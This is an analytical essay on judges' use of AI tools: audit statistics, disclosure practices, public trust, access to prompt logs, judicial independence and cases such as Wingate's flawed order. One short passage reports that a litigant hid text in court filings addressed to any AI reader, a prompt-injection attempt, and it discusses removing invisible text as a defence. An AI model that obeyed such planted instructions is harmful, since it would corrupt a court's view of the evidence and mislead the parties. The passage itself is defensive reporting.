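At the pace of the Los Angeles debt study, a little over 40 minutes a file, one person would need about 207 hours, or roughly five weeks, to audit 299 rulings, and more than a year to audit 2,995. Auditors also miss some faulty rulings. If they recognise only half of the ones they read, they would need to read 598 rulings instead of 299.

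Finding one faulty ruling proves that the fault exists but gives only a vague idea of how common it is. If an auditor reads 299 rulings and finds no faults, they can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%, but a court that issues 10,000 rulings a year could still have dozens of faulty ones.

A log can reduce the number of rulings an auditor must check. In the earlier example of the repealed time limit, 200 of 20,000 small debt rulings, or 1%, were wrong, so an auditor who samples from all of them needs to check 299. Suppose judges wrote 5,000 of the rulings with the faulty version of the tool. If the log includes the version, the auditor can sample from those 5,000, where 4% are wrong, and needs to check 74.

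The auditor first needs a reason to suspect that version. A complaint might provide one, or the court might sample rulings after every update. A national court administration could realistically read a sample of 74 rulings after each update, but not 2,995 rulings every few months.

If the court has kept the full outputs, the auditor can search all of them for the repealed provision instead of sampling. Comparing the results with the signed rulings would then show how often judges and clerks removed it. Suppose the provision appeared in 500 drafts and survived in 200 rulings. Judges and clerks caught the error in the other 300, or 60%. This rate would help the court decide whether to rely on judges' review or to fix the tool first, but a court that kept only labels couldn't calculate it.

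### Why small biases are hard to see

Bias is harder to find than an invented citation, because each ruling may look reasonable on its own. Suppose tenants ask a court for more time before an eviction, and it grants 23% of the requests from one group and 20% of those from another. The gap could be due to chance.

To find a real difference of this size, an auditor usually wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A standard formula gives the number of rulings needed in each group:

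n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.23 and p₂ = 0.20, the audit needs about 2,940 rulings per group. With grant rates of 30% and 20%, about 290 per group would be enough.

A judge who decides 300 such requests a year, half from each group, would need nearly twenty years to reach 2,940 per group. An audit of a single judge can therefore detect only a large bias. A large court or a national system can reach that number in a year or two. This is a reason for courts to keep logs in a common format, since auditors can't easily combine records with different fields.

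A difference that passes this test doesn't prove that the software is biased. The two groups may have had different cases, or the judges may have favoured one group before they had AI. Because the log identifies which rulings involved the tool, the auditor can check whether the gap is wider among them. That comparison requires even more rulings and can mislead if judges tend to use the tool for easy cases. Testing the tool with altered names is a cleaner way to find bias in its outputs, but it doesn't show whether judges act on those outputs.

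### What no log records

Even a perfect log can't establish that the judge read the draft, though its times provide some evidence. A draft of 2,000 words takes about eight minutes to read at a normal pace, so if the judge received it at 9:15 and signed the unchanged text at 9:17, an inspector could reasonably conclude that the judge had not read it properly. A long interval is much weaker evidence that the judge did read it, because a document can stay open for an hour while the judge has lunch. Short viewing times can also mislead, since a judge who prints drafts may seem to have closed them at once.

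A log also can't show what the judge thought. Ojewale and colleagues similarly point out that audit trails in general verify the order of events but not whether one caused another. In the café case, the prompt stated the outcome before the tool wrote anything, which is good evidence that the judge had already reached it. But the judge may have been undecided until an earlier AI summary described the owner's story as inconsistent. An investigator with the summary could see that it might have influenced the judge, but perhaps even the judge couldn't say whether it did.

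A court's log does not record AI use on private accounts, and logging may increase such use. Judges who know that inspectors can read their prompts have a reason to be careful, but also to ask embarrassing questions on a private phone. Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments on whether the possibility of an audit changes behaviour. Courts could run one by logging full content in some places and only the tool, version and time in others, then using anonymous surveys to compare how often judges use private accounts.

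## What litigants gain from being told

Whatever a court logs, what the parties are told depends mostly on the judge, and judges who choose to disclose their use of AI vary widely in how much detail they give.

### A general statement

In August 2026, Sarah Smith, a circuit judge in Madison County, Illinois, published a description of how she uses AI in her standing order, the instructions a judge issues for all cases in her court. The National Law Review reports that she treats AI as a "productivity tool" for tasks such as editing and summarising, and describes her decisions as the product of "independent human judgment". She mostly uses Westlaw CoCounsel, a legal research tool, to research the law, organise complex cases and look for weaknesses in holdings by testing them against case law. She does not enter confidential information.

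A lawyer who reads this before a hearing can put the decisive page of a long exhibit at the front, or ask Smith to read that exhibit in full. In Illinois civil cases, each party may also replace the judge once without giving a reason, if it asks before the judge has ruled on anything substantial. A party who dislikes Smith's methods could therefore switch judges, although the next one may use the same tool without saying so. In most places a party has to show some sign of bias to get another judge, and using software to summarise exhibits is not a sign of bias.

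The statement is much less useful after the ruling. The losing party knows that Smith sometimes summarises documents with AI, but not whether she did so in this case.

### A note in the ruling

A note about the particular case fills that gap. For example, the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) concerned eleven linked tax appeals in the United Kingdom, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over five categories of documents. The judge, Christopher McNall, decided this on the written submissions, without a hearing. He granted most of the first four categories and refused the fifth, which covered HMRC's internal documents and its correspondence with the tax authorities of New Zealand and Mauritius.

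He then added eight paragraphs on AI, which he had not used in a decision before. He had used the secure Copilot system available to judges, mainly to summarise the documents, and had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate. He had done no legal research with it, and he wrote that the judgment applied was "entirely mine". He explained that the case suited AI because both sides had put their whole position in writing and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He repeated the English rule that judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work, but thought it appropriate to do so here.

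The taxpayers could use this disclosure because the summarised documents were the parties' own submissions. They knew what they had argued and could check whether the decision dealt with it. On the category he refused, McNall quotes their claim that the documents "may" be of significant relevance and points out that they did not write "will", which suggests he was working from their actual words. If the taxpayers had found one of their main arguments missing, the disclosure would have given them a plausible explanation to put in an application for permission to appeal, for which they had 56 days.

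But McNall did not attach the summaries or list the documents he had summarised, so the parties had to take his word that he had checked them. The parties would have been worse off in a case about evidence they had not written themselves, such as hours of testimony.

### The questions and answers in full

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, went further in a concurring opinion, in which a judge agrees with the result but adds separate remarks. The case was *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided in May. The parties disagreed about whether James Snell's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful, so he and his clerk asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline qualified. ChatGPT's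 answer to the second question was yes, while Bard's was that it depended on the definition.

None of this decided the case, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that his work did not include building recreational equipment. But Newsom printed both questions and all the answers in an appendix, and recommended "full disclosure" of queries and answers as a best practice. He argued that this could be more transparent than the usual method, since judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. He returned to the topic of using language models later that year, in another concurring opinion in *United States v. Deleon*.

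If the chatbots' answers had decided the case, Snell could have relied on ChatGPT's, the insurer could have pointed to Bard's, and either side could have tried wording the questions differently. Readers could also criticise the second question, which asked the chatbots to apply the word to the facts of the case. Newsom himself came to think that only the general question was proper. Nobody else could have made that criticism if the opinion had said only that "the judge consulted ChatGPT about the word landscaping".

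The judge still chooses what to print. Newsom's appendix leaves out an exchange with ChatGPT about the word "toboggan". The omission is harmless, and he mentions the exchange in a footnote. But if a judge asked the same question five times and printed only the most convenient answer, the appendix would look just as complete, and only a log would show the other four answers.

Printing everything is also easy when the question is one line long, but a judge who uploads a whole case file would do better to attach the AI's summary. The table shows what each form of disclosure would have done for the tenant in the earlier example, whose judge relied on an AI summary of 240 messages. The summary left out the landlord's agreement to a deduction.

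| What the tenant receives | Correcting the error | Getting another judge | Appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general statement, before the case | She can mark the important message in advance | Possible where the rules require no reason | Little help, since she can't tell whether the judge used AI in her case |
| A note in the ruling that AI summarised the messages | She has a reason to reread them | Too late, unless she wins an appeal and the case goes to a new judge | Makes it more plausible that the judge never saw the message |
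| The note and the summary | She can see that the message is missing | As above | Strong evidence that the judge overlooked it |

### Before the ruling or in it

The tenant gains most from a notice about her own case that arrives before the decision. The court could tell both sides that it intends to summarise the messages with software, and ask them to list any they particularly rely on. She would list the message of 14 February, the judge would read it, and nobody would need an appeal. The court could also send both sides the summary and give them a week to point out omissions. English judges already often send lawyers a draft judgment so they can catch slips. In *VP Evans*, the last submission came on 4 July and McNall dealt with the case on 12 August, so a week for comments need not have delayed the decision.

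Early notice has drawbacks. Some litigants would list all 240 messages, and others would argue over the summary's wording as if it were the ruling. Judges also can't always give early notice, because they may not decide to use a tool until they start writing. So it works best when a judge plans to use a tool on evidence, and a note in the ruling can cover other uses.

Colombia's duty and Brazil's option to disclose AI use both concern the ruling, and the EU's future duty to inform people does not specify when. Under South Korean guidelines from February 2025, listed in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, judges should provide "appropriate and sufficient information" about AI use that significantly affects a criminal defendant's rights to a defence and to counsel. A defendant can mostly use those rights only during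 the trial, so a notice in the judgment would come too late to help.

### What disclosure does to trust

Experiments give some support to the fear, apparently behind Brazil's rule, that disclosure makes people trust a ruling less.

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, recruited 1,800 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentence. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned participants to read about a judge who relied only on expertise, combined expertise with an AI tool, or relied fully on the tool. Participants rated legitimacy and fairness from 1 to 5. They also chose words such as "honesty" or "biased" from a list, scored as plus one for each positive word and minus one for each negative word.

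| Average score | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Choice of words | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the drop in legitimacy and fairness for a judge who combines expertise with AI is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The scales probably understate the effect on views of the judge in the story, because three of the four questions behind the fairness score were about judges in general. If reading about AI changed only the answers to the fourth question, which was about this judge's decision, those answers fell by about 0.36 points, compared with 0.09 for the overall score. The choice of words also suggests that the scales understate the effect.

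Black participants rated judges as more legitimate than the other groups did, but this is weak evidence that any group prefers judges who use AI. The rating is an average over all three versions, including the one without AI, and Fine and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how AI affected legitimacy. They still take the higher rating as a sign of greater openness to AI.

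People usually give law some moral weight, and may think an act is wrong partly because a court has ruled against it. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) found, in a survey and two experiments, that this weight shrinks as judges and legislators use AI more extensively.

*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports a different result from Kenya. Its survey gave 2,246 people, representative of the country by age, gender and region, short cases about a simple rule. In one, a man rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall, where the rules forbid it, to stop a violent attack. The court decides the case "guided by legal research" from either a legal researcher or "a special computer program". Participants rated the decisions as almost equally legitimate, at 3.51 with the human researcher and 3.49 with the program. Whether the court followed the rule's purpose (3.59)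 or its wording (3.40) mattered far more.

The kind of use may explain the difference. The American participants read about a tool that helped decide whether someone went to jail, and the Kenyans read about legal research. *Algorithms in the court*, a 2023 study of automating different parts of judging, cites earlier work in which people's views of algorithms also depended on the task. But the two experiments differ in other ways, including the country and the wording. The phrase "a special computer program" may have made people think of a search engine. Settling this would take one experiment with the same case and several uses, such as research, summarising and drafting.

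These experiments also leave out the comparison that matters most for disclosure. Participants in Fine and colleagues' experiment and the Kenyan one read about judges who did or didn't use AI, but not about a judge who used it without saying so and was found out, like Richeri in Chubut. The participants also weren't litigants who had just lost, and a losing party might well treat a note about AI as the reason they lost.

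### Would honest judges lose out?

A judge who discloses using AI may lose trust that a colleague who uses it without saying so keeps. There is good evidence of this effect outside the courts. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper on research summaries, Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people and organisations that disclosed AI use lost trust. The loss was smaller among people who viewed AI favourably.

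The usual proposal, that all judges should have the same duty to disclose AI use so that nobody stands out for being honest, is only a partial answer. In Fine and colleagues' experiment, judges lost trust because they used AI, not because others kept quiet about it, so a uniform duty would spread the loss of trust among judges who use AI but not remove it. Judges who broke the rule would still avoid the loss unless somebody could check. On the other hand, trust that depends on people not knowing how judges work is fragile, and a single stray chatbot line in a ruling can damage it for a whole court.

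A uniform duty would also need a clear definition. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that legal databases have used AI to order search results for decades, so a lawyer told to disclose any "use of AI" may not know whether the duty applies. If judges had to disclose every such use, nearly every ruling would carry the same note and litigants would stop reading it. A county court in North Carolina has a more useful rule for lawyers. According to RAILS (2026), a network for responsible AI in legal services, they must disclose using AI to create, alter or analyse evidence, but not using it to help with drafting or research. Under the same rule, the judge in the tenancy dispute would have to disclose the summary of the messages, but Birss would not have to disclose asking Copilot to check a finished judgment for inconsistencies.

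### Appeals about the tool

Some judges fear that losing parties would use a note about AI as a ground of appeal, and many probably would try. But where an appellant has to show harm, showing that the judge used Copilot is not enough. Litigants have also had rulings corrected without any disclosure. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* mentions a Georgia appeal court that overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law.

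Litigants must show harm, but a short note may not tell them enough to know whether they were harmed. The tenant who learns only that AI summarised her messages can't test her suspicion about the summary, and may appeal to find out. Seeing the summary would settle the question, so more detail could lead to fewer hopeless appeals, although it would also help parties with good ones.

### Writing for the machine

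Litigants who know that a judge uses AI may try to influence the AI. Mondaq reports that a litigant in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* (2026) put hidden text in court filings, addressed to any AI reader, and that the judge, who had used AI aids, caught it.

Keeping the use of AI secret gives courts little protection against hidden text in filings, because a dishonest litigant can easily add it on the off chance that software will read the document. Courts can better protect themselves by removing invisible text from filings before any tool processes them. They could also leave some details out of a notice, such as the tool's standing instructions, because a litigant who knew them could tailor a filing to them.

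Honest litigants will adapt too. A lawyer who expects the judge to use an AI summary will write clear headings and repeat the main point, much as lawyers already do for a busy judge. This favours people who have lawyers, but probably less than a system where experienced lawyers learn from gossip which judges use AI and everyone else has to guess.

### What lawyers have to disclose

Courts have been more willing to require disclosure from lawyers than from judges. According to Sidley (2026), a law firm's survey of American rules, Judge Crone, a federal judge in Texas, requires a certificate with any pleading that a party drafted with AI, confirming that the party has verified the text and that its use of AI has not exposed confidential information. Canada's Federal Court has required parties to disclose AI-generated content since May 2024 and has separate principles for its own members. In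 New Zealand, lawyers need not disclose AI use unless the court asks, and judges need not disclose it at all.

Other courts do not require lawyers to disclose AI use either, often because lawyers already answer for what they file. According to the UNC Law Library, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a certificate on AI use in November 2023 and dropped it in June 2024, after lawyers commented that they were already responsible for accuracy. The Illinois Supreme Court decided that disclosure "should not be required in a pleading". Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, first required lawyers to name their AI tools and explain how they had used them. In a revised version from April 2024, listed by Ropes & Gray, he dropped those details and assured lawyers that disclosure was not meant to "trigger greater judicial scrutiny". According to Law360's *Ill. Magistrate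 Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*, he had found the order no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. Where courts accept lawyers' argument that they are already responsible for their work, judges can fairly make the same argument about their own legal research and drafting.

The rules for expert witnesses are stricter. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, an environmental case in Connecticut, the expert Naomi Oreskes used AI to select Shell documents for closer reading. Shell and the other defendants asked for her prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that the magistrate judge rejected all three of the foundation's arguments for keeping them private. A judge who asks an AI tool which pages of testimony to read does much the same thing, but no party can ask for the judge's prompt.

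Part of this difference is reasonable, since an expert works for one side, which may have an interest in documents going unnoticed. But that mainly supports protecting the judge's prompts, not withholding the fact that the judge used AI. A judge's mistake is also less likely to be caught than a lawyer's, and it "becomes the law", as Schlegel told the ABA Journal. A lawyer's opponent is paid to look for mistakes and will often find them, and the judge is a second check. Only the losing party has much reason to look for the judge's mistakes, and that party may have no lawyer.

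Smith published her statement partly out of fairness, asking how she could expect lawyers to be so careful about AI and not meet the same expectations herself. Her earlier order, which HeplerBroom's *An Illinois Court Responds to Hallucinated Cases* dates to September 2025, requires lawyers in each case to tell their opponents if they have used AI to summarise client records, generate evidence or answer interrogatories, the written questions that parties send each other before trial. Her own statement is general, so when she summarises the same records with the same software, neither side learns of it unless she chooses to add a note.

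## Who may see the record without weakening judicial independence

The parties learn from a note like McNall's that a judge used software, but nothing about what the judge was thinking. A full log of prompts can reveal much more, including doubts and ideas that the judge dropped, which a reader could use against the judge.

### What prompts give away

Suppose a ministry licenses a quarry, the villagers below it sue because they fear for their wells, and a judge cancels the licence. The judge used the court's AI tool four times, and the court logged everything:

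1. The judge asked for a summary of the 600-page file. The summary left out a second water study, which favoured the ministry.
2. Before the hearing, the judge asked for difficult questions to put to the ministry's engineer, and added, "I don't trust him."
3. The judge asked for draft reasons for dismissing the claim because the villagers had sued too late, read the draft and abandoned the idea.
4. The judge asked for draft reasons for cancelling the licence and rewrote most of them.

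The ministry appeals. Only the first entry points to a possible defect in the ruling, but the ministry's lawyers would probably prefer the next two. They could quote the second as proof of bias, although a judge is allowed to doubt a written report before hearing its author. They could quote the third to argue that the judge knew the claim was late. A minister who disliked the ruling could also leak the second entry to a newspaper, or keep it to use against the judge when the judge applied for promotion.

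Some of the harm would occur even if nobody ever opened the log. A judge who expects the ministry to read it has a reason not to type "I don't trust him". Losing that remark matters little, but the judge also has a reason not to ask for the best case against the villagers, which is one of the more valuable uses of these tools.

How serious this is depends on who reads the log. An appeal judge can do little with the second entry, but the ministry that licensed the quarry can do a lot with it. So the fear is a good reason to keep the log from some readers, but a weaker reason not to have one.

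### Secrecy of deliberation and the mental-process rule

In civil-law countries, whose law rests mainly on codes, judges rely on the secrecy of deliberation, as Chubut's high court did when it excused Richeri from accounting for his materials. Judges also have a duty to keep that secrecy. French judges swear to do so, and German judges must stay silent about deliberations even after leaving office. The rule makes most sense for a panel, because outsiders who knew how each member had voted could reward or punish members individually. When a judge sits alone, everyone knows who decided, so secrecy protects only how the judge reached the decision.

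Judges owe this duty themselves, so it also counts against some uses of AI. A judge who types a provisional view of a witness into a public chatbot has arguably disclosed part of the deliberation to the company that runs it.

In the United States, courts reach a similar result by refusing to let litigants probe a decision-maker's mental processes. In the leading case, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), agents at livestock markets challenged the rates that the Secretary of Agriculture allowed them to charge. The trial court let them question him about how he had reached his conclusions, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and how he had consulted his subordinates. The Supreme Court held that this questioning was improper.

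The Secretary was not a judge, but the U.S. Supreme Court had held in 1936, earlier in the same dispute, that his power over rates was judicial in nature. In an older case about railway taxes, the Court had called it "wholly improper" to cross-examine members of a tax board about "the operation of their minds". It compared them with jurors and arbitrators, and said that a judge might have even greater immunity.

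The questions in *Morgan* about how the Secretary studied the record and whom he consulted cover much the same ground as an AI log, so a judge could plausibly invoke the case to keep a log closed. But the agents in *Morgan* wanted to put the decision-maker on the witness stand. A court intrudes much less if it keeps a record of its own software and lets an appeal judge read part of it. The 1936 ruling also matters here, because it required whoever decides to consider the evidence personally. The 1941 ruling left the agents with a right to have the Secretary study the record, but did not let them ask him whether he had done so.

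### France and China

France has gone furthest in stopping outsiders from studying individual judges. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed banning anyone from reusing the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The ban became law in March 2019 in almost the same words, and offenders risk up to five years in prison.

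The reason was the planned release of court rulings as open data. According to *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a blog post by pommedeterresautee, whose testimony the official inquiry cited, the inquiry feared that companies would profile and score judges. Litigants could then look for a favourable court or campaign against particular judges. People might also come to believe that a case's result depends on the judge.

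These rulings were going to be public anyway, so if comparing them by judge is dangerous enough to be a crime, comparing judges' prompts must be at least as dangerous. But the ban also prevents anyone outside the courts from checking whether a named judge evicts tenants far more often than colleagues do. Because it targets the reuse of data, it probably does little to stop a court's own hierarchy from comparing its judges.

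Chinese courts have built their systems largely around supervision by that hierarchy. The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2022) issued opinions on AI that resemble European guidelines in several respects. AI may never replace the judge, users may decline it or stop using it at any time, and its use must be traceable. But the opinions also allow AI results to be used as a reference for the "supervision and management" of judging. The Court also asks courts to support software that flags rulings that deviate from the norm and checks for irregular conduct.

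A more recent guide from a Shenzhen court and three research bodies, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 孟 and 刘, 2026), sets out principles for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. The system should record the decision process as it happens, partly to encourage judges to decide prudently, and should log everything the agents do. The technical and trial-management departments jointly control which tools the agents may use. The guide keeps the data on a closed internal network, which protects judges from companies. It does not limit who inside the court may read the logs or restrict their use in evaluating judges.

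*被敞视的法官* (樊, 2024) explains why that omission matters, though it covers digital case systems in general, not prompts. Chinese rules require these systems to keep "full-process traces". Supervisors used to see a report beforehand or a file afterwards, but can now look at a case at any stage. One court in Taizhou tracks 60 risk points and issues red, yellow and blue warnings. The data also feeds into appraisals that affect promotion, bonuses and discipline.

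Fan compares this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. Fan argues that a judge in that position does best by following the standard answer, even when a case is unusual. The argument is theoretical, and Fan does not measure whether judges' rulings have changed. Jia (贾, 2024), in *论数字法院*, defends the same monitoring, describing uninterrupted quality review and risk warnings as part of how courts modernise, provided that judges keep their central role.

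None of these Chinese texts requires courts to appraise judges by their prompts. But if a court adds prompts to a system that already appraises judges by their traces, someone would have to write a rule to keep the prompts out of the appraisals.

### Dependence as a threat to independence

Supporters of an open log can reply that a judge may already be influenced in ways nobody can see. In the bulletin by Montalbán Losada and colleagues, Sandra Piñeiro Vilas proposes adding "independencia cognitiva" (cognitive independence) to the classical idea of judicial independence. The bulletin's editorial defines it as a judge's real ability to form their own view, understand the reasons for a tool's recommendation, and depart from it when the case requires.

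Classical independence protects judges from people who might give them orders. Software doesn't give orders, so a judge can depend on it and still feel free. In the quarry case, nobody pressed the judge to ignore the second water study, but a judge who read only the summary could not have weighed it. Keeping the log secret would protect this judge from the ministry but would not solve that problem. Even in China, where supervisors watch judges closely, top judge Zhang Jun warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, as Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports.

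Understanding the reasons for a recommendation is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. It is easier to observe whether a judge departs from recommendations. A judge could find from their own log, for example, that they had accepted the tool's conclusion in 198 of the last 200 cases. That wouldn't prove dependence, since the tool may usually be right, but an honest judge would want to know it.

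### Who runs the software

Whoever controls the system that stores the log can undermine any rule about who may read it. Satterthwaite relays the UN Secretary-General's concerns that governments and companies can influence judges through the design and training of court software, and that judges may face reprisals for departing from its recommendations. She adds that a few states and companies control the technology, and thinks it vital that judiciaries regulate their own use of it.

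Zheng (郑, 2025) argues in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* that the companies that build and maintain systems for Chinese courts also, in practice, process the data, control parts of the procedure and take part in judging. Zheng therefore wants rules that limit their participation.

The same problem arises where government bodies help to build or supply judges' tools, as in England and Spain. This doesn't mean that anyone there reads prompts. But if a government department ran the quarry judge's tool, its technicians could probably read "I don't trust him" while the government was appealing against the ruling. The judiciary should at least hold the encryption keys.

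Judges who avoid the court's log by using a private chatbot still create a record, which a company holds. Roth and Wexler (2026) cite a case in which American prosecutors defended a warrant served on OpenAI for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts. Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, advises judges never to share links to their chats, because shared ChatGPT conversations had reportedly appeared in Google search results.

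### A private note or a letter to an expert?

Whether secrecy covers a prompt depends partly on what a prompt is. American courts have begun to address this question, but only for parties, lawyers and expert witnesses. Charlotin's *AI Privilege* database covers parties' use of AI and listed nine rulings when last updated.

According to Roth and Wexler, those who want to protect litigants' chats mostly argue that a chatbot is a tool, like a notepad. A contributor to Harvard's JOLT Digest replies that "the law protects relationships, not functionalities", and points out that nobody argues that calculators deserve a privilege because they compute like accountants.

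In February 2026, two federal courts differed on whether to protect litigants' AI records from disclosure. A judge in New York refused to protect 31 documents that a criminal defendant had created with a public AI platform. The defendant had acted without his lawyer's direction, and the platform's policy allowed it to share data with third parties, including the government, according to Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026). In Michigan, a magistrate judge protected the ChatGPT queries of a litigant without a lawyer as material prepared for the lawsuit, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026).

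If a judge's prompt counts as a private note, nobody else may read it and the judge may delete it. The judge must also keep it private, which rules out public chatbots. The comparison fits the AI's output less well, because a margin note contains what the judge already thought, while a summary or draft may contain a precedent the judge had never heard of.

If a prompt is treated like a letter to an expert, the parties should see both the prompt and the reply and have a chance to comment. A judge who wrote to a hydrologist about the villagers' wells would normally have to let both sides answer. But applying this rule to every prompt would also show the ministry the second and third entries, and judges would soon stop using prompts to try out ideas.

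A better test is whether the exchange brought in something the parties had no chance to answer. The abandoned draft about lateness did not affect the ruling, so the judge can treat it as a note. The questions for the engineer came up at the hearing, where he could answer them. The summary is different because the judge viewed the evidence through it, and neither side knew what it left out. It also contains none of the judge's thinking, so disclosing it would do little to weaken judicial independence.

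Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* describes a ruling that made a similar division for a litigant, protecting the plaintiff's chats but requiring disclosure of the case materials the plaintiff had given to ChatGPT. For a judge, a list of uploaded documents would show whether the second water study had reached the tool, without revealing anything about the engineer.

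### Five readers for the same log

The ministry's appeal could go quite differently depending on who may open the log.

| Who may read it | What this protects | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | The judge's doubts, from everyone | Anything the judge doesn't volunteer |
| The court's administration | The judge, from the parties and the press | How the administration uses what it reads |
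| The appeal court, on a sealed copy | The judge's doubts, from the parties and the administration | Rulings that nobody appeals |
| The parties, on request | The parties' chance to contest the tool's influence | What the parties do with the judge's doubts |
| Outside auditors, with names removed | Individual judges, if nobody can identify them | Whether this particular ruling was sound |

If only the judge can read the log, the ministry depends on the judge to disclose what it shows. A judge who had gone back to the file and read the second study might gladly produce evidence of it, but one who hadn't would have good reason to stay silent.

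The court's administration is well placed to fix faulty tools, but it may also decide on judges' careers. Ramos (2026), in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*, examines this dual role in Brazil, where the National Council of Justice (CNJ) both writes the AI rules and disciplines judges. He argues that the CNJ's resolutions already produce a "livre convencimento orientado" (guided free conviction), and that judges tend to comply at once, without much thought about whether a rule binds them.

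One of Ramos's examples is a protocol on gender. The CNJ issued it as a recommendation in 2022, made it binding in 2023, and in February 2025 censured a judge who had let a prosecutor make misogynist remarks at a jury trial, partly for not following it. Guidance on prompts could become a ground for discipline just as quickly, though few people would object to that sanction and Ramos values the CNJ's work. A court that gives its administration access to the logs should keep the office that reads them separate from the one that handles promotions, and record each time someone opens a log. Chinese rules contain a version of the second safeguard. Fan notes that court leaders must leave traces in the system when they supervise a case.

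Appeal courts could use an existing procedure and read the record privately. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge of that court privately read ChatGPT conversations that a plaintiff had withheld, then ruled on whether they were protected. In the quarry case, the ministry would point out that the reasons never mention the second study. The appeal court would open the first entry, tell both sides that the summary had omitted the study, and leave the rest sealed.

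This seems the best design for individual rulings, though it has problems. The ministry needs a visible gap in the reasons before it can ask for the record, and a carefully worded ruling may not have one. Appeal judges can't forget what they have read, and in some countries they influence the careers of the judges below them, so a court officer outside the appeal could pick out the relevant entry for them. In Chubut, the high court's ruling on secrecy would probably be an obstacle.

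Letting the parties read the whole record would be the most reliable way to expose the summary's omission, but it would also give the ministry the quotation about the engineer. A right to see only the summaries of evidence and the list of uploaded documents would give the ministry nearly everything it legitimately needs. The villagers would benefit from the same right if the omitted study had favoured them.

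Outside auditors are better suited to checking whether the tool often omits expert reports from its summaries. A French report published by Vie publique proposed that professional users could obtain fuller texts of rulings under agreements with the Court of Cassation. These agreements would set conditions on reusing the texts and passing them to others. Auditors could sign similar agreements to see the logs.

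Removing names would not be enough, because if a court decided only one quarry case that year, anyone could look up the judge. A French proposal on published rulings, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, would have let courts mask other identifying details where a judge's safety or privacy was at risk. Auditors could also work only with the tool's outputs and agree not to identify anyone.

A court can combine these designs. Judges could always read their own logs, while the administration could see only the tool, version and time. Auditors could see anonymised outputs, and the parties could see summaries of the evidence. The rest would be sealed, and the appeal court could open it when it had a concrete reason. Someone would still hold the key, so a court with as many roles as Chubut's high court could split it between an appeal judge and an outsider, such as the bar association, and require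 both to open an entry.

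## Do discipline and appeals work when nothing was recorded?

In the best-known cases of judges who got into trouble over AI, nobody had a log to consult, sealed or open. The parties, appeal judges and disciplinary bodies had only the ruling, any chatbot text the judge had forgotten to delete, and the judge's own explanation. These cases are therefore a fair test of whether reasons, appeals and discipline are enough without a log.

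### A restraining order full of inventions

In April 2025, Mississippi passed H.B. 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and the teaching of "divisive concepts" in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and activist groups sued the state's attorney general, Lynn Fitch. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until a judge can consider the matter properly.

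Much of the order was false. PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a partisan commentary hostile to Wingate, quotes the appeal court's count. The order included 11 plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, "declarations" from four people who did not exist or had never taken part, and false quotations from the law. It also said the law had already ended DEI programmes at three colleges, but those programmes were apparently invented.

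The state's lawyers asked for a correction two days later, and the other side did not object. Wingate replaced the order the next day and took the original off the docket, the court's public list of filings in a case. When the state asked him to restore the original and explain the errors, he refused, calling them "clerical" and saying no further explanation was warranted. In September, in another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge made a lawyer explain under oath how non-existent authorities had got into a brief.

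Charles Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out this contrast in a letter to Wingate on 6 October. He asked nine questions, including which AI tool and version anyone in Wingate's chambers had used, and how. Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October in an unsworn letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, who was to pass it on. He gave his account of the clerk, Perplexity and the unreviewed draft. He also wrote that the clerk had entered only public information, and that he had removed the order so that nobody, particularly people without lawyers, would cite it. The clerk's office had kept a copy. A second clerk now reviews every draft before Wingate sees it, and all cited cases are printed out and attached to the final version.

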